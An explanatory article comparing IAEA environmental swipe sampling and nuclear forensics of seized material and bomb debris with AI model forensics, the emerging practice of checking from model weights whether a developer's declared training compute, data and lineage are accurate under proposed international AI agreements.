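# Nuclear forensics and environmental sampling as precedents for AI model forensics

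## What are nuclear forensics, environmental sampling and AI model forensics?

Nuclear forensics, environmental sampling and AI model forensics are methods of inferring past activity from the traces it left. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces at a site with cotton cloth and measure the dust to learn what nuclear work was done there. In nuclear forensics, laboratories examine nuclear material seized by police or border guards, or the debris of a nuclear explosion, to establish what it is, how it was made and where it may have come from. AI model forensics is much newer and far less settled. Its practitioners try to infer from a finished model what data its developer trained it on, how much computing the training used, and which earlier model, if any, it was built from.

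The comparison now matters in practice because several groups have drafted international agreements to limit the training of very capable AI models. Such an agreement would require members to report what they train, and someone would have to check those reports, as nuclear inspectors have checked governments' reports since 1962.

### Uranium, plutonium and safeguards

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but the element's isotopes differ in their number of neutrons. The number in a name such as uranium-235 is the total of protons and neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but not uranium-238, so most power reactors, and any uranium bomb, need a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Raising that share is called enrichment. The IAEA's *Safeguards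 Glossary* (2022) classifies enriched uranium as low enriched if it contains less than 20% uranium-235 and high enriched if it contains 20% or more. A state could use high enriched uranium in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further.

Plutonium, the other main bomb material, occurs in nature only in trace amounts. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, and engineers separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Reactors also produce uranium-236, which natural uranium contains almost none of. A laboratory can therefore learn a good deal about a sample's past by measuring its isotopic composition (the proportions of its isotopes). Uranium with 60% uranium-235 has been through an enrichment plant, and uranium with a measurable share of uranium-236 has been in a reactor or has mixed with material that was.

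The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. It does this checking under safeguards agreements, in which a state agrees to declare its nuclear material and how it uses it, and to let IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

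A state's declaration can contain errors or omissions, and omissions are much harder to find. The agency's results for 2024 illustrate this difficulty. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more locations. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

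### Searching a place and tracing a material

Inspectors use environmental sampling mainly to check for nuclear material that a state has not declared, while many other safeguards methods confirm the type and quantity of declared material. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes the purpose of swipes as "to verify the absence of undeclared nuclear material." The idea came from Iraq in the 1990s, where bombing had wrecked a nuclear facility and inspectors could not collect conventional samples. They wiped pieces of the damaged equipment with cotton towels, which picked up uranium of every grade from depleted (below the natural share of uranium-235) to highly enriched. Stephan Vogt, the head of the agency's sample laboratory, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen in which a speck of dust survives any amount of cleaning.

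The IAEA now uses environmental sampling routinely. By 2021 it had collected around 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to its *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, and its laboratories could detect uranium or plutonium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram. Inspectors use that sensitivity to look for evidence of undeclared activity, meaning work that the state failed to report as its agreement required. They start with a known place and the state's declaration about it, and check whether the declaration is complete.

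A nuclear forensic examination, by contrast, starts with material that is already in the laboratory and whose origin nobody knows or admits. The field took shape in the mid-1990s, when reports of smuggled nuclear and radioactive material increased and national authorities wanted to know how, when and where it had been produced. The IAEA's 2015 guide *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations* places the work within criminal and security investigations, which are each state's responsibility. The agency advises, but a national police force normally handles the case, which may end in a national court, whereas a swipe sample belongs to the agency and helps show whether a government has kept an international commitment. The two practices share many instruments, including the mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass.

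Neither practice can establish on its own who is responsible. That judgement, called attribution, combines forensic findings with intelligence and police evidence. *Nuclear Forensics*, by a working group of the American Physical Society (APS) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), describes forensics as one piece of attribution that may help a great deal or very little, depending on the case. For example, if a laboratory shows that a seized gram of plutonium came from a particular kind of reactor, the finding narrows the list of places where the plutonium could have originated, but it does not show who stole it, who sold it, or whether the government that owned the reactor knew.

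The working group also noted that nuclear forensics had changed since the Cold War, when scientists analysing debris from foreign nuclear tests mostly knew whose test it was and wanted to learn about the bomb. Investigators of smuggled material or a terrorist explosion now want to identify the source. To do that, they need data on material from many countries, and those countries keep much of that data to themselves.

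### What there is to examine in an AI model

The proposed agreements concern models that are large neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are typically random at first. Developers train the network by running examples through it, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. What the model can do afterwards depends on its weights, so someone who copies the file of weights and knows the network's layout has the model.

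Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, generally on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, to make it better at tasks such as following instructions or writing code. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A fine-tuned model descends from another model's weights, a relationship called lineage. A distilled model may get much of its ability from its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights.

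Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second will carry out a little under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in ten days at full speed. A hundred such chips would need a hundred days to reach the same total. Many proposals use training compute as their measure because it roughly indicates how capable a model might be, and because large amounts of it require hardware that is expensive and hard to hide.

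Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "AI forensics" to mean the investigation of AI systems themselves, though the term often refers to detectives using AI to sort through evidence. They classify investigations by what the investigator can access: the model's internals and training records, only the logs and settings of a deployed system, or only its inputs and outputs. They have in mind incidents such as an AI financial adviser that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, focus on criminal cases and catalogue the traces an investigator might find, including the final model, the base model the developer fine-tuned, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They report that many of these traces have no established technique of analysis.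 Model forensics is the part of this young field that works from the weights.

### The question an agreement would raise

Such work could be used under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under Article IV, states would agree, with some exceptions, not to carry out training runs above a certain amount of compute, the Strict Threshold. Runs above a lower Monitored Threshold would need inspectors' approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. States would have to hand over checkpoints and the final trained model from monitored runs if the agreement's technical body asked for them.

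Suppose it does ask, and receives a file of weights along with a declaration. Model forensics then has to establish whether the developer trained this model as declared, and from what. This means checking the compute, since a run reported as small may have been large, as well as the data and the model's lineage. Lineage may matter most, because a declaration can describe a run accurately and still mislead. For example, a developer could secretly pretrain a huge model, fine-tune it openly and declare only the fine-tuning. The declared run would be real and small, but the report would omit nearly all of the compute behind the model.

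An AI model examiner checks a declaration for omissions, as a nuclear safeguards inspector does, but has the model itself to examine, like a forensic chemist with a seized sample. Model forensics therefore cannot be used on a model that nobody hands over, leaks or publishes. Finding secret data centres is a separate problem, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that it is the part of enforcement that fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

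As of October 2026, no treaty limits training runs or uses model forensics, and the technique is marginal even in proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposed agreements that depend on control of hardware. Four of the eight include cryptographic proofs of training, by which a developer would show that a declared run produced the declared model, and three include rerunning parts of the declared work to check that the results match. Both methods rely on records that the developer supplies. None of the categories covers examining finished weights for a history that the developer has not disclosed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which raises the possibility that future AI treaties will imitate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, likewise focuses on recording a computing cluster's data traffic while it runs.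 Most designers of verification schemes would rather monitor training than reconstruct it afterwards, which is sensible where monitoring is possible. Reconstruction becomes relevant when monitoring has failed or never took place.

### From a trace to a process

Analysts who examine a swipe sample, a seized pellet of nuclear material or a file of model weights infer an unobserved cause from an observable effect. They always need a signature, a reference to compare it with, and an account of rival explanations.

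A signature is a measurable feature that separates one origin or process from another. In a plant declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, dust enriched to 60% suggests that the operators broke their declaration. The mere presence of uranium dust doesn't help an inspector judge this, because it would be there either way. The IAEA's guide on nuclear forensics warns that a single isotopic measurement usually cannot tie a sample to one source, and recommends combining isotopic measurements with analysis of chemical impurities and the material's fine structure.

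Examiners need a reference to interpret a measurement. For comparative signatures, the reference is a collection of known samples. The exact dimensions of a fresh reactor fuel pellet, for example, often identify its manufacturer, but only to someone who has a catalogue of manufacturers' pellets. Other signatures are predictive, meaning that known science is enough to interpret them. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a plutonium sample can show when the plutonium was last purified, without comparison to other samples. For swipes, the agency also builds a baseline for each location from earlier samples and evaluates later results against it. An examiner of AI models would need either models whose training history is known beyond doubt or a theory of training good enough to predict how a given history affects the weights.

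Real evidence can have more than one explanation. A particle of highly enriched uranium on a swipe may have arrived on an inspector's sleeve, which is why the sampling procedure includes swiping the team's own hands and clothing before they enter. According to the forensic guide, analysts can be confident in an interpretation only if they have considered the alternatives and plainly stated the uncertainty in their measurements and comparisons. Even a hurried preliminary report should list the alternatives that remain credible. People investigating AI models will need to do the same. If a model produces phrases typical of a competitor's, its developer may have deliberately distilled the competitor's model, or may have trained on web pages where other people had posted its output.

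Ruling things out is often easier than identifying the source. The same guide says that examiners who cannot determine how or where a material was made may still be able to exclude certain processes, and it considers this useful because it narrows the investigation. Ruling things out could also be the more realistic goal for an AI agreement. Inspectors who can show that a set of weights does not fit its declaration have good grounds to demand the training records, even if they cannot tell what happened.

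## How does a cotton swipe reveal undeclared nuclear work?

Swipe sampling works because nuclear plants leak. Fluids under pressure seep past the seals of pumps and valves, and moving solid material raises particles small enough to pass through the finest ventilation filters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress, concluded that good engineering can reduce such releases but not stop them. The escaped material is usually far too little to harm anyone. It settles on equipment and ledges, and people and air currents carry some of it into corridors and neighbouring rooms, so inspectors can often learn what goes on in a process hall without wiping anything inside it.

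Enrichment plants produce this kind of dust when they leak small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the compound they process. It is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when warmed. Gas that escapes reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a solid that drifts down as fine particles. Each particle keeps the isotopic composition that the gas had where it leaked.

### The marks of enrichment, reactors and reprocessing

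Uranium gas is enriched in many small steps as it passes through a chain of machines called a cascade. Each stage sends slightly enriched gas forward and slightly depleted gas back. Leaks can happen at any stage, so the dust in a plant ranges from depleted uranium up to the highest enrichment the operators have reached. Dust enriched well above the declared level is therefore strong evidence against the declaration.

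Uranium-234 can help identify how uranium was enriched. Centrifuges and the older diffusion plants concentrate uranium-234 along with uranium-235, because both are lighter than uranium-238. Electromagnetic and laser methods can separate uranium-234 from uranium-235, so they leave a different ratio of the two.

Reactors leave other marks, including uranium-236 and plutonium. The IAEA's 2011 manual *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* gives the calculated contents of a particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, here in millions of atoms:

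| Isotope | Natural uranium | Natural, briefly irradiated | Low enriched (4%) | Low enriched, long irradiated | High enriched (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,600 | 9,310 | 600 |
| Uranium-236 | none | 1.2 | none | 45 | under 1 |
| Uranium-235 | 72 | 64 | 400 | 155 | 9,300 |
| Uranium-234 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Plutonium-239 | none | 5.5 | none | 57 | none |

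Uranium-236 forms when an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, and even a short time in a reactor produces more than a million atoms of it in a particle of this size. It can also reach enrichment plants. Spent fuel may still hold a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does, so some operators recover the uranium, including the uranium-236, and enrich it again. If inspectors find uranium-236 in an enrichment plant, they know the plant has handled uranium from spent fuel. Someone must have reprocessed that fuel, and probably separated its plutonium too. But this may have happened in another country, and long ago, since uranium-236 can linger in a plant for years and contaminate later batches of natural uranium.

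Reprocessing releases much more material than a working reactor, whose fuel sits in sealed tubes inside a pressure vessel. Workers chop up the spent fuel and dissolve it in acid, which frees the trapped gases, and traces of uranium, plutonium and fission products (the fragments of split atoms) escape in fumes and liquids. According to the manual, plutonium-239 makes up only about 0.6% of the atoms in a long-irradiated particle, so a particle that is mostly plutonium must have gone through chemical separation. The plutonium's isotopes also indicate how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because plutonium-239 gradually turns into plutonium-240 there, an isotope that bomb designers want to avoid.

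Even uranium with natural isotope proportions can be informative. Inspectors call uranium anthropogenic if it shows signs that people chemically processed it, whatever its enrichment. For example, a uranyl fluoride particle is anthropogenic because it comes from a gas that people make for enrichment.

### Iraq's secret programme

IAEA inspectors first relied on such marks in Iraq in 1991. Iraq had used the roughly one month between the end of the Gulf War and the first inspection to hide its most incriminating equipment and prepare cover stories for the rest. During eight inspections that year, the inspectors collected 389 samples of nuclear material and 464 samples of other material, including dust, soil, plants, water and pieces of buildings. Donohue and Zeisler (1992), who worked at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, recalled that some samples required new methods of analysis.

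The laboratories found uranium whose isotopic composition matched nothing Iraq had declared, and Iraq had no known enrichment capability. Some of the uranium was extremely depleted. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, commercial plants of the time left about 0.3% uranium-235 in their waste, and only electromagnetic or laser separation could have depleted the uranium as much as the samples showed. Few experts thought Iraq had overtaken Western laser research. They were also slow to accept that it had used electromagnetic separation, because the United States had quickly abandoned that method as wasteful after using it for the Hiroshima bomb. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence forced Iraqi officials to admit to an electromagnetic programme. Inspectors later recovered parts of the separation machines, called calutrons, and one sample from them contained just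 0.06% uranium-235.

The early sampling also had problems. A scientist from an American national laboratory apparently left particles from his own workplace at several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. The concrete in one building contained 25 parts per million of natural uranium, close to the level of a minable ore. After contamination ruined some samples, the agency paid more attention to cleanliness and to double-bagging each sample.

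The agency then tested the method in and around 12 nuclear facilities in cooperating countries. Its Board of Governors approved environmental sampling in 1995, and routine collection began in January 1996, mainly in enrichment plants and in hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski count some 2,000 swipe samples from more than 100 facilities in the first five years in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*. At first inspectors could take swipes only where they already had access for inspections. The additional protocol, which the Board adopted in 1997, allowed them to sample many more places, including some that a state had not declared.

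IAEA staff believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's secret work, which was next to buildings that inspectors visited. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious, noting that Iraq might have put the work elsewhere if it had expected swipes. But that would have cost more, and other forms of surveillance might have detected the work.

### From the wall to the laboratory

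Technicians pack the swipes, each ten centimetres square, with gloves, labels, a form, a pen and bags in a clean room, where filters keep dust out of the air. Inspectors could collect soil or water instead, but a swipe weighs almost nothing, the cotton contains very little uranium of its own, and it is easy to take several from the same spot. Inspectors can also enter the buildings, where the dust is less diluted than in the fields outside. David Donohue of the agency's laboratory told Dawn that good places to wipe include the areas around ventilation systems, where particles collect.

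Inspectors work in pairs to avoid contaminating the sample. One wipes the surface and handles the dirty cloths, while the other touches only the clean equipment. They seal each cloth in a bag and put that bag inside another. At first, inspectors took many separate samples at each site, but they later combined dust from a larger area into one sample, which reduced laboratory work without making the method less sensitive.

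At Seibersdorf, staff replace the label with a code so that the analysts do not know which country the cloth came from. They first screen the cloth in its bag, using a gamma-ray detector for an hour to pick up radioactive isotopes such as caesium-137, a fission product. A robot arm then holds the bagged cloth in front of an X-ray tube for four or five hours. The X-rays make uranium atoms emit other X-rays, which show roughly how much uranium is on the cloth and where.

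A cloth that shows nothing at this stage may still carry important evidence, because the X-ray system detects uranium only above about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. That works out to nearly 7,000 one-micrometre particles on an area the size of a fingernail. Staff use the screening results to ship the sample safely and to decide what to look for.

Evaluators in Vienna then assign at least two laboratories to examine the samples in detail. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* reports that the agency collected over 470 environmental samples in 2021 and analysed about a fifth of them in its own laboratory. Sixteen outside laboratories in its Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) handled the rest. The agency adds disguised test samples to the shipments to check the laboratories' work.

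### The whole cloth or single particles

In bulk analysis, a laboratory measures all the material on the swipe together. Technicians burn the cotton at 600°C, dissolve the ash in acid, archive some of the solution and chemically separate out the uranium and plutonium. To measure the quantity of uranium, they add a known amount of an isotope that is rare or absent in the sample, such as uranium-233, to one portion. If they later count twice as many uranium-238 atoms as uranium-233 atoms, the portion contained twice as many uranium-238 atoms as the uranium-233 atoms they added. They measure another portion without the added isotope to find the proportions of the sample's own isotopes, whether natural or altered.

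The counting requires a mass spectrometer, which turns atoms into ions by giving them an electric charge, then accelerates them through a magnetic field, where lighter ions curve more sharply than heavier ones. (A calutron works on the same principle but collects the separated atoms instead of counting them.) Spectrometers differ mainly in how they produce the ions. An inductively coupled plasma instrument sprays the dissolved sample into an extremely hot gas. It is quick, and the IAEA's can detect about 10<sup>-15</sup> grams of uranium or plutonium (about 2.5 million atoms of uranium). A thermal ionisation instrument heats the sample on a metal filament until it gives off ions, and laboratories use it when they need the most accurate ratios.

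Bulk analysis measures the average enrichment of a sample, which can hide the few particles inspectors are looking for. Suppose a hypothetical swipe carries 10,000 particles of uranium enriched to 4%, as declared, and ten particles of the same size enriched to 93%. The average is about 4.09%. The laboratory's uncertainty for such a ratio is between 1% and 5% of the value, so it could hardly tell this swipe from one carrying only the declared uranium. Measuring the particles one at a time would clearly distinguish the ten from the rest. A laboratory that measured only 3,000 particles, chosen at random, would still have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

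Bradley, Burleson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping of uranium particles on J-type swipes with microextraction-ICP-MS*, demonstrated the same effect on a small scale. They placed natural and depleted uranium particles on small cellulose swipes and extracted the uranium from one two-by-four-millimetre spot at a time. They could distinguish the two kinds of particle in different spots, but when one of each lay in the same spot, the measured isotope ratio reflected the mixture.

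In particle analysis, analysts must find a few specks of uranium among millions of grains of ordinary dust. In the fission-track method, they spread the particles on plastic film and put it in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. Etching the plastic with acid or another liquid makes the tracks visible under a microscope. A small particle with many tracks probably contains highly enriched material, so an analyst moves it to the filament of a thermal ionisation instrument.

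A secondary ion mass spectrometer can both find particles and measure them. A beam of oxygen ions strikes the dust and knocks ions out of it. The machine makes one image from the uranium-235 ions and then another from the uranium-238 ions. Uranium particles appear as bright spots, and the ratio between the two images gives the enrichment of each one. Each image covers an area only 150 micrometres wide, but a session of 100 to 200 images can cover several thousand particles, according to an estimate in the IAEA's manual. The operator can then aim the beam at an interesting particle to measure its rarer isotopes.

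Newer, larger versions of this instrument separate masses more finely, which helps distinguish uranium atoms from molecules of nearly the same mass. An atom of lead-208 joined to one of aluminium-27, for instance, can be mistaken for uranium-235. The European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe uses one of these instruments, and the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* reports that locating the uranium particles and measuring all their isotopes takes under 24 hours. The laboratory can analyse about 100 samples a year.

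In 1995 particle analysis was slow and expensive, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected bulk analysis to be enough at most facilities. In the field trials, the two methods had given roughly the same results on samples rich in particles. The IAEA now does particle analysis on every sample, often with bulk analysis in parallel. Automation probably explains much of the change, since a particle analysis now usually takes a few days and a bulk analysis three to four weeks. Bulk analysis is still useful because it can detect a smaller total amount of material, including material spread too thinly to find as particles.

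### How much one particle can tell

The number of atoms in a particle limits how precisely anyone can measure it. The following figures are calculated, not measured. A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre across contains about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium, or 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 9 × 10<sup>7</sup> atoms are uranium-235 and 7 × 10<sup>5</sup> are uranium-234.

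A spectrometer detects only some of these atoms. If it counts 1%, it records 900,000 atoms of uranium-235 and 7,000 of uranium-234. Ions arrive at random, so repeated counts that average N typically differ from that average by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. For these two counts from the same particle, the error is about 0.1% for uranium-235 and 1.2% for uranium-234.

Ordinary secondary ion instruments do worse than this. The manual gives their yield as about 0.1%, which practical losses can reduce to 0.01%. At that lower yield, the counts fall to 9,000 and 70, and the errors rise to about 1% and 12%. This fits the manual's statement that these instruments can measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a pure one-micrometre particle only to within 1% to 5%.

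Size matters even more, because a particle a tenth as wide contains a thousandth as many atoms. A spectrometer that counted 1% of them would record about 900 atoms of uranium-235 but only seven of uranium-234, giving the uranium-234 count an error of nearly 40%. Analysts can often say roughly how enriched such a particle is, but not much about how someone enriched it. They also have to expect a few among thousands of tiny particles to look unusual by chance.

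### From a measurement to a finding

Evaluators in Vienna compare the results with the declaration and the baseline for that place, and also consider what else should be present. Reprocessing fuel, for instance, should leave fission products as well as plutonium, and perhaps traces of tributyl phosphate, a solvent that reprocessing plants use. When something does not fit, the first step is to check whether it is real. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), the laboratory can recheck its results, the agency can analyse archived material, or inspectors can go back for new samples.

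Even a confirmed result is weak evidence of how much uranium was in the building. Bulk analysis measures the amount on the cloth, which also depends on how badly the equipment leaked, how thoroughly people cleaned and where the inspector wiped. A single particle of high enriched uranium could have come from a few grams in a laboratory or from enough for a bomb.

Dating the particles is difficult for a similar reason. Uranium decays so slowly that, according to the manual, a one-micrometre particle of 93% enriched uranium produces only about 2,800 atoms of thorium-230 and 92 of protactinium-231 in ten years. A spectrometer that counted 1% of them would record about 28 thorium atoms and one protactinium atom. Plutonium particles and fission products in a hot cell are easier to date because they decay faster. With uranium, inspectors may do better to compare swipes from different years. If highly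 enriched particles appear where earlier swipes found none, they probably arrived in between, although the earlier swipes may have missed them.

A swipe also does not show who brought the material, or whether anyone processed it at the place where inspectors found it. The particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment or on a visitor's shoes. After the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, it had to ask Iran repeatedly to explain how they got there.

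Finding nothing is even weaker evidence, because a small, carefully engineered enrichment plant with very good filters could be hard to detect, and inspectors cannot wipe the walls of a building they do not know about. Sampling the air across whole regions might help find such a building, but a 1999 study for the agency concluded that the cost could be high even under the best conditions. A state could also deliberately spread contamination to confuse inspectors, though it would risk provoking a much larger search.

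## How is the origin of seized material or bomb debris worked out?

A laboratory that receives seized nuclear material usually has far more to analyse than one that receives a swipe sample. Twenty milligrams of uranium, roughly the weight of a grain of rice, is four billion times the amount in a one-micrometre particle. Seized material also keeps its original physical and chemical form, which an explosion would destroy. The APS and AAAS working group counted 1,080 confirmed incidents from 1993 to 2006 in the IAEA's trafficking database. About a quarter involved nuclear material, and the rest other radioactive sources.

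Officers at the scene use portable detectors to check whether they have found, for example, a radioactive source stolen from a hospital or something a bomb-maker could use. The package then goes to a laboratory, along with a record of everyone who has handled it. Examiners study the nuclear material and collect fingerprints, fibres and pollen from the package. After the first measurements, they use each result to help choose the next test instead of following a fixed routine.

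### Composition, impurities and grains

The isotopic composition of plutonium depends partly on the type of reactor that made it. To see how much an examiner could learn from this without reference samples, the working group simulated several reactor types and compared their plutonium at the same plutonium-239 content (93.8%). Reactors that run on natural uranium were easy to tell from those that run on enriched fuel. But plutonium from the American Hanford design was nearly identical to plutonium from a Canadian design that India and Pakistan later used for their weapons programmes. Plutonium from Britain's Calder Hall design was distinguishable, but North Korea has used that design too.

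Highly enriched uranium was even harder to attribute to a source. In the simulations, uranium-236, a sign of reprocessed fuel, still made up about 1.3% of the weapon-grade product after enrichment. However, gas centrifuges and the older diffusion plants leave such similar traces that the isotopes alone may not show which was used.

Impurities can help fill such gaps. Gallium in plutonium suggests that someone wanted to stabilise the metal, and gadolinium in uranium suggests reactor fuel, because manufacturers add it to absorb neutrons. Iron and chromium can come from stainless steel tools. Examiners also measure the isotopes of minor elements such as sulphur, strontium, neodymium and lead (Varga, Nicholl and colleagues, 2018, *Measurement of the 231Pa/235U ratio for the age determination of uranium materials*). Some of these isotope ratios vary by region, so they may indicate where the material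 was mined or processed.

The size and shape of the grains in a uranium powder, seen under an electron microscope, are evidence of the chemical process that produced it. Two factories can make the same compound with visibly different grains.

Even so, the working group cautioned that such features do not identify a source as specifically as fingerprints or DNA identify a person. The share of uranium-234 in natural uranium, for example, typically varies by about 10% either way. It can vary as much among ores from one region as between regions, and enrichment or use in a reactor would probably erase the pattern.

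### Dating the last purification

Examiners can also work out when someone last purified the material. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. Purification removes the thorium, and new thorium then builds up at a known rate.

Let N<sub>p</sub> and N<sub>d</sub> be the numbers of parent and daughter atoms in the sample today. Each isotope has a decay constant λ, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by its half-life. If the sample contained no daughter atoms at the start, then after t years:

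N<sub>d</sub>/N<sub>p</sub> = [λ<sub>p</sub>/(λ<sub>d</sub> − λ<sub>p</sub>)] × [1 − exp(−(λ<sub>d</sub> − λ<sub>p</sub>)t)]

The laboratory measures the ratio on the left and solves for the age:

t = −ln[1 − (N<sub>d</sub>/N<sub>p</sub>)(λ<sub>d</sub> − λ<sub>p</sub>)/λ<sub>p</sub>] / (λ<sub>d</sub> − λ<sub>p</sub>)

In *Radiochronometry Guidance*, Williams, Gaffney and Kristo (2016) give an example in which the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 was 4.3458 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. They used half-lives of 245,250 years for uranium-234 and 75,690 years for thorium-230, which make λ<sub>p</sub> about 2.826 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year and λ<sub>d</sub> about 9.158 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year. The formula then gives an age of 1.538 years. For a sample this young, a shortcut gives the same answer. A million atoms of uranium-234 produce about 2.826 atoms of thorium-230 a year, so 4.3458 atoms take about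 1.538 years to build up. The laboratory had separated the thorium for measurement on 22 January 2014, so the uranium was last purified on 9 July 2012, give or take four and a half days.

That date was correct. The sample came from a batch that European Commission scientists had made as a reference for this kind of test. In *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b*, Venchiarutti, Varga and colleagues (2015) give the recorded time of purification as 11:08 a.m. on 9 July 2012. When they checked the batch about eight months later, each portion they measured contained only about a trillionth of a gram of thorium-230.

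Commercial plants don't purify uranium so carefully. Stanley (2012), in *A beginner's guide to uranium chronometry in nuclear forensics and safeguards*, compares known and calculated ages for the products of several uranium mills. Material from the Denison mill in Canada was 37.8 years old, but the formula gave an age of about 3,370 years. A little leftover thorium is enough to cause an error this large. Undisturbed ore contains about 31 atoms of thorium-230 for every 100 of uranium-234, so even if a mill removed 97% of the thorium, its product would look more than 3,000 years old on the day it was made.

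This assumption about purification matters more than how the error bars are calculated. Macsik and Pommé (2026) calculated the uncertainty of uranium-thorium ages in three ways and got closely consistent results. But an error bar of a few days covers only uncertainty in the measurement and the half-lives, not the possibility that the plant failed to remove all the thorium.

Any thorium left in uranium after purification makes it look older than it is, so the calculated age is a maximum as long as no thorium has escaped since. If that age is two years, examiners can rule out a plant that closed ten years ago as the place where the uranium was last purified.

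A second parent-daughter pair can test the assumption. Uranium-235 decays, through a short-lived intermediate, into protactinium-231, which behaves differently from thorium in chemical processing. If both pairs give the same date, that is very probably when the producer purified the uranium. If they disagree, the later date is the better guide. Williams and colleagues describe a hypothetical sample with a thorium date of April 2003 and a protactinium date of October 1941. Its producer must have finished it in 2003 or later, using a process that left about 60 atoms of protactinium-231 per billion atoms of uranium-235. If a forger added thorium to make uranium look older, the two dates would no longer match.

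Plutonium has several such pairs, and specialists differ on which one usually gives the older date. The working group reported that in American weapon-grade plutonium it was often the americium pair, because some americium had remained after purification. Williams and colleagues generally expect uranium to give the older date, reasoning that plutonium plants remove americium more efficiently than they remove uranium. Both may be right about different plants, in which case the mismatch between dates could help an examiner tell one plant's product from another's.

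A calculated age can help link two samples even when it is far from the true age. Gaffney, Eppich and colleagues note in *Radiochronometry for Nuclear Forensics* (2016) that comparing the calculated ages of two samples requires no assumption about how they were purified. If police in two countries seized uranium with an apparent age of 3,370 years, that could not be its true age, but the match would give investigators good reason to suspect that both samples came from the same batch.

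### Collecting and reading bomb debris

A nuclear explosion turns the bomb into an extremely hot gas, leaving no grains or pellets to examine. As the gas cools, some of the material stays in the crater, mixed with melted rock. Much of the rest condenses on dust and falls downwind, and some drifts away in a cloud. The crater is too radioactive to enter at first, so teams collect fallout from the ground while aircraft sample the cloud. A laboratory needs only about a billionth of the bomb's fission products, or a few hundred billionths of a gram.

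A representative sample of bomb debris is hard to get because elements with high boiling points condense early and those with low boiling points condense late, so debris from the ground and the cloud contains different proportions of them. Analysts need samples from several places to correct for this. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a review of the American programme, warned that poor samples would weaken every later step. It recommended that a technical expert from the Department of Energy always accompany the soldiers who collect debris on the ground.

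Much of the bomb's fuel does not split in the explosion. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) calls the isotopes of this leftover fuel the most important forensic information in the debris. They show whether the bomb used uranium, plutonium or both, and how close the fuel was to weapon grade. Analysts can again use americium to date the plutonium. But the explosion changes the proportions of some isotopes, so analysts use computer models to work out the fuel's original composition.

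Fission products show how much of the fuel split. About six in every hundred fissions lead to an atom of molybdenum-99, whether the fuel is uranium-235 or plutonium. A laboratory can count those atoms and correct for decay to estimate how many fissions its sample represents. Other fission products help identify the fuel. Plutonium, for example, yields several times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does.

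Suppose analysts find four atoms of unsplit plutonium for every fission, which means a fifth of the plutonium split. They can learn the bomb's total energy separately, for example from earthquake sensors. If it was 21 kilotons, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> atoms split, since a kiloton takes roughly 1.45 × 10<sup>23</sup> fissions. The bomb then held five times that many plutonium atoms, or about six kilograms. This calculation works only if nothing but plutonium split.

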